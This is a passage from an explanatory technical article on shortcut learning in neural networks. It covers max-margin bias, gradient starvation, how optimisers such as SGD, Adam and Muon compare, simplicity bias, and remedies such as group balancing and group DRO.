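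In the two-cue model, the majority photographs require w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and the minority photographs require w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A colour cue of size 300 would give the same limit.

Gradient descent approaches its limiting direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from the limiting direction generally falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. Nagarajan and colleagues solved a slightly simpler version of the model exactly. In their version, both cues have size 1, the loss on each example is e^(−m), where m is the example's margin, and the steps are infinitely small. When the cues agree on 95% of examples, the majority margin at time t is ln(1 + 1.9t) and the minority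 margin is ln(1 + 0.1t).

| Training time t | Training loss | Colour weight as a share of the animal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 11% |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls a thousandfold but colour's share only halves. The colour weight rises towards ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, and stays there, so colour's share falls only because the animal weight keeps growing.

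Some of the delay comes from using a fixed step size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for linear models with the exponential loss, much larger steps that compensate for the vanishing gradient make the distance shrink in proportion to ln t/√t.

Neural networks show the same effect. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a dataset, one with a planted cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating an example adds no new constraint to the max-margin problem, so in a linear model it changes the gradients during training but not the solution that gradient descent converges to. After the duplication, a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs both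 relied more on the planted cue.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network classifies an example confidently using one cue, its error on that example is close to zero, so the example produces almost no gradient for any other cue. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In the two-cue model with perfect correlation, a classifier without a colour input reaches a probability of 0.99 on its training photographs when the animal weight is 4.6. With a colour cue of size 1, it reaches that probability at an animal weight of 2.3, and with a colour cue of size 3, at 0.46. At that point, the gradient on each weight is a fiftieth of what it was at the start.

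*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature j, which is roughly how much that feature adds to the correct scores. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Strengthening one feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the other. The paper proves this for training with the cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, when the two features overlap slightly in the examples that contain them and one is stronger than the other. The proof applies to a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

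The paper's simplest experiment, which has no such restriction, trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift of the points made a straight boundary just possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard regularisation methods brought back the curved boundary.

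Both papers point out that starvation can also be useful, because a network that leaves weak features unlearned is less likely to fit quirks of individual examples. *Gradient Starvation* gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position, so a network trained on the book can predict every move from the arrows. The paper argues that learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and that the harm arises because nothing in training then makes the network learn chess.

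Images that break the shortcut preserve some of the gradient towards the intended cue, and Qiu and colleagues calculated how much. Suppose part of a network has learned a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and gives calibrated probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The average error is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient towards the intended cue is therefore 19% of what it would be without the shortcut. The general formula is 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of images on which the shortcut agrees with the label. This gives 4% when they agree 99% of the time and zero when they always agree. On this calculation, an imperfect shortcut slows the network in learning to recognize the animal but does not stop it.

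### When the limit itself uses colour

In the limit, the two-cue model ignores colour, partly because every sheep gives the same animal signal. Some real sheep are small, distant or half hidden, and give a fainter signal. The faintest sheep among 950 majority photographs will usually be fainter than the faintest among 50 minority photographs, because there are more majority photographs.

Suppose that the faintest animal signal is 0.2 among the majority photographs and 1 among the minority photographs, and that the colour signal has size 1. A classifier that uses only the animal needs a weight of 5 to give the faintest majority photograph a margin of 1. A classifier with a weight of 1.67 on the animal and 0.67 on colour also gives every training photograph a margin of at least 1, and the sum of its squared weights is 3.2 instead of 25. This classifier is the max-margin solution. It gives a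 faint sheep on a beach a score of about −0.33, and further training does not correct this mistake.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They proved that the max-margin solution must rely on the planted cue when fitting the minority takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole collection. In experiments on digit and CIFAR-10 images, they found that fitting more examples does require larger weights. They also proved, for a class of deliberately easy tasks, that a linear classifier doesn't rely on the cue when neither kind of skew is present.

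Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reach a similar conclusion even when the intended cue always equals the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut has size 10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and every example includes 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples and tested it on new ones in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

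The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, with a loss of around a billionth, but stayed below 40% on the test. It scored about 90% on new examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. These figures came from training without an explicit penalty on large weights, but adding one did not remove the dependence on the shortcut.

The explanation is again the size of the weights. To give an example a margin of 1, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the intended cue but only 0.1 on a shortcut of size 10. The shortcut gets the minority examples wrong, but the classifier can correct these errors using each example's random numbers, which identify it like a fingerprint. Adding a small multiple of one minority example's random numbers to the weights changes that example's score by about 298 times the multiple, because all the contributions add up. It changes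 any other example's score by only about 17 times the multiple (the square root of 298), because most of the contributions cancel. The classifier can therefore memorise the minority examples one by one with little effect on the rest, but this doesn't help it classify new minority examples.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended cue when the minority is small enough and both the shortcut and the number of random inputs are large enough. Accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. A classifier that used only the intended cue would give every example the same margin, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't favor equal margins, since it can approach zero with very unequal ones as long as they all keep growing.

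This account fits the fully trained Waterbirds network, which had probably memorised many of its minority photographs. An image network has no separate set of random inputs, but each photograph contains plenty of accidental detail that could serve the same purpose. The theorem's conclusion depends on the size of the shortcut, and the theorem doesn't determine that size for photographs.

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, made the difference in size more extreme. In their artificial version of the cow and camel problem, the animal's inputs are a hundredth the size of the background's, and the background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of the examples. The animal's inputs determine the label completely, but using them alone takes very large weights. After ordinary training, the classifier got 40% to 47% of test examples wrong when their backgrounds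 were shuffled at random. When the training backgrounds were shuffled too, the error was zero, so the small size of the animal's inputs alone did not prevent the classifier from learning to use them.

### A shortcut in a network that has to build the harder cue

In all these linear models the animal is a ready-made input, but a real network has to construct it from pixels that mean little on their own. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the full training, from random starting weights, of a small network that has to do something comparable.

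Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone helps predict the label, because examples that start with +1 are split evenly between the two labels, and no weighted sum of the two numbers can give the right answer. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a small minority of examples, and the network can use it directly. The remaining numbers are random.

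The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. An output weight then adds the result to the score or subtracts it. Training uses ordinary SGD on the cross-entropy loss, with fresh examples in every batch, and updates all the weights at once. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that such a network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples when there is no shortcut.

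In the first phase, the network's scores are close to zero and all the errors are close to one half, as in the first step of the two-cue model. At first, some neurons have a shortcut weight with the wrong sign, so they lower the score when the shortcut value is +1. SGD reverses these signs within very few steps. A larger shortcut weight then increases the gradient on the same neuron's output weight, and vice versa, so the shortcut weight grows exponentially.

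The XOR weights also grow exponentially in this phase, and nothing is suppressing them yet, but they start far behind. Whether a neuron is on or off depends mostly on the many random inputs, and the first two numbers produce a useful gradient only in the rare cases where they change whether it is on. The steady push that starts the XOR weights growing is therefore about √d times smaller than the shortcut's, or 100 times smaller for a list of 10,000 numbers. By the end of the first phase, the shortcut determines nearly all of the network's answers.

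The second phase takes up most of the training. The margins are now nearly equal and opposite, at about +γ for majority examples and −γ for minority ones. As γ grows, the errors on the majority shrink in proportion to e^(−γ). The shortcut keeps growing, but more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights slows by a similar factor. In the first phase the shortcut only grew faster than the XOR weights, but now it slows their growth, which is another case of gradient starvation, this time in a nonlinear network.

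According to the theorem, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, accuracy at the end of this phase is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a positive constant. Majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0 as d grows. By then the network has been trained on about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly with d. For smaller starting weights, the proof uses larger batches, so the network is trained on many more examples and still doesn't learn XOR.

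### Why the theorem needs a vanishing minority

The proof requires the minority's share, q, to be much smaller than 1/ln d, so that share must shrink toward zero as the lists get longer. In the second phase, the shortcut weight stops growing when the errors on the minority balance those on the majority, which happens at a margin of ln((1 − q)/q). For a minority of 5%, that is 2.9, the margin at which the green rule of the 1,000 photographs is calibrated. If q stays fixed, γ can't grow beyond this point for long, and the suppression of XOR stops getting stronger. The proof requires γ to reach about ln(ln d), which is possible only if q is below 1/ln d. For a million inputs, 1/ln d is about 7%, but the result is about the limit of large d, so it gives no exact threshold for any particular network.

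LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with 100 inputs and either 10 or 50 neurons. With a minority group of 10%, the shortcut dominated and XOR stayed suppressed throughout the run they display. With larger minorities, the shortcut weights rose quickly and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. When the minority was large enough, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, with some neurons still responding to the shortcut while others computed XOR.

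They also worked out an idealised version with one neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows at a rate of

R = 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of training time when the minority is 5%, 59 when it is 1%, and 400 when it is 0.1%. In this version, a small but fixed minority therefore delays learning the intended cue but doesn't prevent it. The theorem itself covers only a training run of limited length, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

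### Simple and complex patterns

XOR is a parity function of degree 2. A parity of degree k is the product of k inputs, each +1 or −1, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1. Any selection of fewer than k inputs carries no information about the parity. Qiu and colleagues used parities of different degrees as the shortcut and the intended cue to vary how complex each one was.

For parities, they calculated the gradients at the start of training. Each extra input in a parity shrinks its first gradient by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the first gradient for a shortcut of degree 4 is about a million times as large as that for an intended cue of degree 10. The shortcut's gradient also contains the factor (2p − 1), as in the two-cue model. Complexity therefore affects the first step in the same way as size, although all the inputs here are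 equally large.

This also suggests why a shortcut has to be fairly reliable before it does much harm. If the two patterns are similar in complexity, the factor (2p − 1) can make the shortcut's first gradient smaller than the other pattern's. Qiu and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the sudden rise in learning time they measured beyond a certain correlation. They also suggest that a strong correlation makes it harder for gradient descent to undo the shortcut once the network has learned it.

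Parities are an extreme case because a network gains nothing from learning part of one. Qiu and colleagues therefore also used staircase functions, which are built from sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn the first term, use it to find the second, and then find later terms in the same way. With these functions, the networks learned the shortcut and the intended cue partly at the same time. So networks don't always follow the order in the XOR theorem, where they learn the shortcut first and the intended cue later, if at all. Recognising an animal in a photograph may be more like learning a staircase, since a network can make some progress by detecting wool or legs before it can recognise a whole sheep.

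In the parity and staircase experiments, separate groups of neurons learned the two cues, as in the XOR simulations. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues showed that, late in training, the neurons that learned the shortcut receive no gradient towards the intended cue. These neurons use up part of the network's capacity, and a small network might not have enough left to learn the intended cue at all.

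### What the theory leaves out

The proofs cover linear classifiers, networks wide enough to behave almost linearly, and networks with a single hidden layer. The results are weaker for deeper networks. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that for one broad class of networks, gradient descent approaches a direction that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin but may not achieve it. Vardi adds that the bias of networks such as ResNets is not yet well understood. Most of the shortcut experiments on photographs used ResNets, so the margin argument applies to them only by analogy. Results about the limit of endless training may also be a poor guide to a network that stops after a few hundred passes through its data. At that stage, Vardi notes, the starting weights can still matter a great deal.

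Nobody has measured the number 3 in the two-cue model on real photographs either. Each of these models uses cues of a chosen size or complexity, placed in separate inputs. The theory shows that gradient descent favours a cue with a larger first gradient, but it can't predict how much larger the gradient from a meadow is than that from a sheep.

The starting weights also matter. All of these calculations begin with weights that are zero or small and random, whereas engineers usually start from a network that can already recognise animals. Suppose that the animal weight in the two-cue model starts at 3 and the colour weight at zero, and that colour matches the label perfectly. When the classifier gives meadow sheep a probability of 0.99, it gives a beach sheep 0.85 and so classifies it correctly. But each update still adds three times as much to the colour weight as to the animal weight. By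 the time the probability for meadow sheep reaches 0.999, the probability for the beach sheep has dropped to 0.47, and the classifier gets it wrong.

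## Whether stochastic gradient descent itself is the cause

Most of the experiments and proofs so far concern networks trained by SGD or a similar method, so they can't show whether another way of finding the weights would have avoided the shortcut. Some researchers have tested this by changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, while keeping the network and data the same. Others have done without gradients, drawing random sets of weights until some fitted the training data.

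The random choice of batches, which makes SGD "stochastic", is probably not the cause. The two-cue model used every photograph in every step and still relied more on colour.

### How Adam and Muon change the update

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so in the two-cue model colour contributed nine times as much to the score as the animal did.

Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, largely cancels the size of the gradient. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

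−η × m / √v

At Adam's first step, m is the gradient and √v is its size, so every weight moves by η, up or down. Later steps are less uniform, but a weight with consistently small gradients still moves about as far as one with large gradients. In the two-cue model with perfect correlation, the colour gradient is always three times the animal gradient. Adam cancels this factor and gives both inputs the same weight, w. Colour then contributes three times as much as the animal instead of nine times, but a sheep on a beach scores w − 3w = −2w, so the classifier still gets it wrong.

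The optimiser Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any update to that matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength (singular value). Muon is designed to set all the non-zero strengths to 1 (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*). If the gradient contains one pattern of strength 9 and another of strength 1, SGD moves nine times as far along the strong one, while Muon moves equally far along both. Muon usually trains faster than older optimisers, and the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used it.

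The difference also changes the order of learning. In a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights, gradient descent learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to √s and it finishes the weakest first. With strengths of 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weak pattern as the strong one, while the simplified Muon takes three times as long to learn the strong pattern as the weak one.

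### A straight boundary and a bent one

The main evidence against SGD comes from *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Its artificial task has two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates.

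A two-layer network trained by gradient descent learned the straight boundary, and one trained by Adam learned a bent one. Vasudeva and colleagues proved the first result for gradient descent with infinitely small steps and the second for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Under gradient descent, the horizontal part of the gradient gradually turns every neuron towards the horizontal. The simplified Adam ignores the sizes of the two parts, so the vertical part has as much effect as the horizontal part.

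The proof assumes unlimited data and a loss that keeps falling at the same rate however large the margin becomes. Under this loss, confident answers don't reduce the gradient, so gradient starvation can't be the reason for the straight boundary. The bent boundary was also only slightly better, with Adam's test accuracy 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher in experiments on various versions of the task.

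The gap between SGD and Adam was much larger when the researchers added a shortcut. They put a red patch in the corner of every handwritten 0 and a green patch in the corner of every 1 and 2, trained two-layer networks to separate the 0s from the rest, and then swapped the colours. The network trained by SGD classified 66.6% of the swapped images correctly, compared with 86% for the one trained by Adam.

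They also compared the optimisers on standard datasets, where the results were less uniform. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its spread over repeated runs.

| Task | Unintended cue | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA: is the person's hair blond? | gender | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| Digits stacked on vehicles: car or truck? | digit, right 95% of the time | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |
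| MultiNLI: how does one sentence relate to another? | negation words | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments: is an online comment toxic? | mentions of race, gender or religion | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

On Waterbirds, the closest of these tasks to the sheep example, Adam's 1.5-point advantage over SGD is smaller than the spread between Adam's runs. Vasudeva and colleagues also chose Adam's settings from four combinations but used a single combination from earlier work for SGD. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence that changing the optimiser helps.

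The largest gap by far is in CivilComments, where accuracy averaged equally over the groups was also 11 points lower with SGD, so SGD may have trained that network less well. On the stacked images, Adam gave clearly better results, but the networks trained with it still misclassified most of the worst group. When the digit indicated the correct class 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with SGD and 0.2% with Adam.

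Adam doesn't always avoid the shortcut at the start either. Networks trained on artificial strings like those of Qiu and colleagues, with a one-input shortcut that was right 90% of the time, learned the shortcut early with both optimisers. Networks trained with Adam later mostly lost it and reached 99.2% accuracy on new strings. Those trained with SGD kept it and reached 89.5%, or about 95% to 96% with other starting weights.

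### Cases where SGD does better

Dragutinović and colleagues found that the comparison can give the opposite result. They added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, with a different fixed position for each digit. A small convolutional network could therefore classify the digit by its shape or by the pixel. They tested the trained networks on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in another digit's position.

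At the pixel's default brightness, the network trained by SGD relied on the digit for longer than the one trained by Muon. At the end of training, when the two cues disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still favored the digit in a run ten times as long. Adam also did worse than SGD in this test.

The order of SGD and Muon reversed when the pixel was bright enough. This fits the theory that SGD learns the strongest pattern first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both together, which helps when SGD would learn the pixel first. The same reversal occurred when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

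These comparisons use the highest accuracy each network reached during training. A designer could stop training at that point only by using test images on which the shortcut fails. The networks kept information about both cues throughout, so the optimiser changed how much the network relied on each cue rather than whether it had learned the cue.

If a meadow is a stronger signal than a sheep, it is like the bright pixel, and Muon might reduce a classifier's dependence on it. But Muon could increase dependence on a fainter cue, such as a small mark left by an X-ray scanner.

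Zhang and Liu (2026) found in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* that the best optimiser also changes from task to task. They trained small networks with one hidden layer, using Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum, which carries over most of the previous step into the next. In one task, the label was the majority vote of 17 separate signals. A single stronger cue agreed with the label about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing.

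| Accuracy in the voting task | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 98.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Cue disagrees with the label | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| All test examples, network trained without the cue | 80.4% | 79.8% | 79.9% |

All three optimisers produced networks that relied heavily on the cue, and Muon's relied on it most. Removing the cue from training raised overall accuracy by 12 to 18 points, while the best and worst optimisers differed by only about 5 points when the cue was present. In another task, the label depended on pairs of signals, and the cue matched the label about 65% of the time. There, Muon did best on the conflicting examples, scoring 83.4% to SGD's 81.7% and Adam's 72.3%. The tasks differ in several ways, so they don't show why the order changed.

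A third task had no shortcut but thousands of irrelevant inputs. Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimiser configurations on it, and all scored at chance (49.9% to 50.5%) on the hardest half of the examples. They then fixed the weights on the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, so the network still received these inputs but couldn't adapt to them. Accuracy on the hard examples rose to between 68% and 71% with SGD, Adam and Muon. This change also cut the trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, which may partly explain the improvement.

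SGD can also learn a complicated rule better than Adam or Muon when there is no easier cue. On a task that required computing the parity of ten inputs, Zhang and Liu measured 84.8% accuracy with SGD, 78.1% with Adam and 75.0% with Muon. Muon might have done better with a lower learning rate, since the lowest one they tried worked best.

### Finding a network by guessing

Guess-and-check uses no gradients. A program draws every weight at random, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and tries again if it doesn't. This is practical only for very small training sets. Random guessing would correctly label 16 examples from two classes about once in 65,000 tries, and each additional example would double the expected number of tries.

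Earlier work had suggested that the choice of optimiser might not matter much. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. All the resulting networks did far better on new examples than a linear model.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that with few training examples, several gradient-free methods, including guess-and-check, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Their volume hypothesis is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data occupy far more volume than those that don't. Almost any search would then be likely to find a good one. By the same reasoning, the sheep failure would come from the network's design and the photographs, because a random search might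 find the green rule as easily as SGD does.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, and such large weights make the network's scores large too. Once the network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is therefore low, so the gradients nearly vanish and training almost stops.

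Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check didn't change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number scales these networks' scores without changing their answers.

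They then varied the size of the network. Adding neurons to each layer improved the results of SGD but hardly affected those of guess-and-check, so they attributed the benefit of a wider network to SGD. Adding layers made the results of both methods similarly worse, which they attributed to the architecture.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied the same question mathematically in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), using matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a network fills in the missing entries of a matrix. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse on new data as the network gets wider, and so does worse than gradient descent, but gets better as the network gets deeper. Their result for width supports Peleg and Hein's, but their result for depth is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's.

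The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and found that typical networks with a low training loss often did at least as well on new data as those trained by SGD.

To study collections of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. These networks still have far too many possible settings to check one by one, so the team used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm records how often it has reached each combination of training and test accuracy, and avoids those it has already reached often. From this record it estimates how many settings produce each combination. The table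 shows the results for the simplest of three networks on the task of recognising all ten digits.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Network trained with gradients, in small batches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

Gradient training was always better, but its lead shrank as the number of images grew. The lead also shrank between 30 and 600 images for the other networks and for pictures of clothes, although in a few cases it rose slightly between 300 and 600. The gradient-trained networks used Adam, so the comparison is with gradient training in general rather than with SGD. Training on all the images at every step usually gave higher accuracy than training in small batches, which is further evidence that SGD's randomness isn't why it works.

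Peleg and Hein measured accuracy on ordinary new images, as did Pakman and colleagues. Neither study planted a second cue that could conflict with the first, so their results don't show whether a random search would find a network that relies on the grass or one that relies on the animal. Pakman and colleagues also point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the test examples as well as its training set.

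### Simple functions before any training

If most random networks compute simple functions, a preference for simple rules can exist before training starts. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving small two-input networks random weights and plotting each network's output over a grid of points as a greyscale image. Simple functions produce broad, smooth areas of grey, while complex ones produce fine patterns. The researchers measured complexity in several ways, including how much fine detail the image contained and how far a compression program could shrink it, and the measures mostly agreed.

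The results depended on the networks' activation function, the fixed function each neuron applies to its weighted sum. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of how many layers they had or how large their weights were.

| Makes random networks simpler | Makes them more complex | Little effect |
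|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Sine, Gaussian and tanh activation functions | Number of neurons per layer |
| Connections that let a signal skip a layer | More layers, with most activation functions | Size of the constants added to each sum |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network | Multiplying internal values together | |

Not all neural networks, therefore, are biased towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network without this bias, in which fine and coarse detail were equally likely. Its random outputs looked like noise. When they repeated the gradient-free experiment of Chiang and colleagues, the experiment still worked with a different loss function but failed with this network, so the result depended on the architecture.

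They also tested whether the bias of the untrained network affects shortcut learning. Each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and the correct answer was a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. They trained two-layer networks by gradient descent, varying the activation function and a multiplier in front of it. Architectures whose untrained networks computed simpler functions learned to use the colour. Those with intermediate complexity learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell again at higher complexity.

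This experiment shows that architecture can change which cue a network uses even when the network is trained by gradient descent. But the networks and images were small, and Teney and colleagues don't rule out a separate contribution from gradient descent. They note that gradient descent can also reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find.

### How much each part contributes

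The data had the largest effect in these comparisons. Changing the optimiser on Waterbirds changed worst-group accuracy by about 1.5 points, while removing the 240 mismatched pictures in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points. When the background correlates perfectly with the label, the training data contain no information about which cue the designer intended, whichever optimiser is used.

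Architecture can matter as much as the data when it makes a cue unavailable. The network that ignored position, for example, couldn't use a patch in the corner. In other cases, architecture changes how simple each cue is for the network to use. But changing the architecture doesn't always help, since the fully connected network, convolutional network and transformer tested by Scimeca and colleagues all relied on colour.

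The role of the loss is less clear, because few of these experiments changed it alone. Cross-entropy allows very unequal margins, which is central to Puli and colleagues' explanation of shortcuts. But Vasudeva and colleagues derived a straight boundary with a different loss, so gradient descent can be biased toward a simple rule without cross-entropy.

Changing the optimiser made almost no difference on Waterbirds and a difference of about 20 points with the coloured patches. With the telltale pixel, the difference could go in either direction. We can't use these results to assign each part a fixed share of the failure, because its effect depends on the other parts. But they are evidence against the idea that SGD alone causes the sheep failure. Replacing SGD with Adam or Muon might reduce a classifier's dependence on grass, but it probably wouldn't make the classifier reliable on photos of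 sheep on a beach.

### What simplicity bias is good for

Simplicity bias makes a large network more likely to learn a rule that works beyond the training set instead of memorising each photograph. Teney and colleagues built a network without this bias. It could learn by gradient descent like any other, but they found it "practically useless".

Too strong a bias towards simple functions can also prevent a network from learning the right rule. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on sums in modular arithmetic, where the answer switches back and forth as the total rises. The networks learned the version with the fewest switches, but on the harder versions they fitted every training example and failed on new ones. Some networks biased towards more complex functions succeeded on those harder versions.

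Dragutinović and colleagues show how learning patterns one at a time can help a network find a rule that many examples share. In one task, seven input sources each represented the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and seven outputs all had to give the same response to each number. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. With SGD, it also gave the correct responses for the other 35. With the simplified Muon, it was accurate on the 14 trained pairings but did poorly on the rest.

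They found a similar difference in a small transformer that predicted the next number in sequences around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forward by one, two or three places, or backward by one or three. The transformer trained by SGD could also continue sequences that moved backward by two, which it had never seen, while those trained by Muon and Adam could not. But when the researchers used cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, or added layer normalisation, the transformer trained by SGD also failed on the backward-by-two sequences.

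## What has to be added before the classifier relies on the animal

On Waterbirds, changing the training pictures had a much larger effect than changing the optimiser. Repairs therefore often start with the pictures, though researchers have also changed the loss, retrained part of the network and trained several classifiers at once. Each repair also tests what causes the failure, because if a network starts to rely on the bird after one change, whatever stayed the same can't have been preventing it. Most successful repairs also add information missing from the original labels, such as each picture's background.

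### Balancing the groups

The simplest fix is to train on equal numbers of every combination of label and background. With the 1,000 photographs, a designer could keep all 50 minority photographs and 50 of the majority ones. Half the sheep and half the other photographs would then show grass, so a green rule could do no better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.69. In the two-cue model, the first gradient step would leave the colour weight unchanged. To balance the groups, the designer has to know the background of every training photograph as well as its label.

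*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% after training on a balanced subset of Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training on the whole set. Since the training set has 56 waterbirds on land, a fully balanced subset contains at most 224 of its 4,795 pictures.

Fazla and Hashemi separated the effect of the training set's balance from the effect of its size. Networks trained on a random tenth of the pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 92.7% when the random tenth was balanced by group. Training on all the pictures, with the two kinds of bird weighted equally, gave 81.2%.

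Training on the balanced sets used the same loss and gradient-based method, so neither prevents a network from learning to use the bird. Networks in these comparisons are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which probably explains why a few hundred pictures are enough.

### Changing what training reduces

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, keeps all the pictures but replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

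minimise over w: max over g of [ (1/n_g) × Σ ℓᵢ(w), summed over the examples i in group g ]

w stands for all the network's weights, n_g is the number of examples in group g, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The green rule's average loss on the 1,000 photographs is 0.20, but its worst-group loss is 3.00. Guessing has a worst-group loss of 0.69, so the green rule is worse than guessing under this objective. In practice, group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss during training.

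A large network can achieve a low worst-group loss by memorising the training pictures. Once it fits all of them, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, and training on the worst-group loss favours using the bird no more than training on the average loss does. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong penalties on large weights or with early stopping.

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, doesn't require background labels for the training pictures. It trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut first, so that its errors are mostly minority examples. The green rule's errors are exactly the 50 minority photographs. Counting each of them 19 times would give them the same total weight as the other 950, and grass would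 no longer predict the label.

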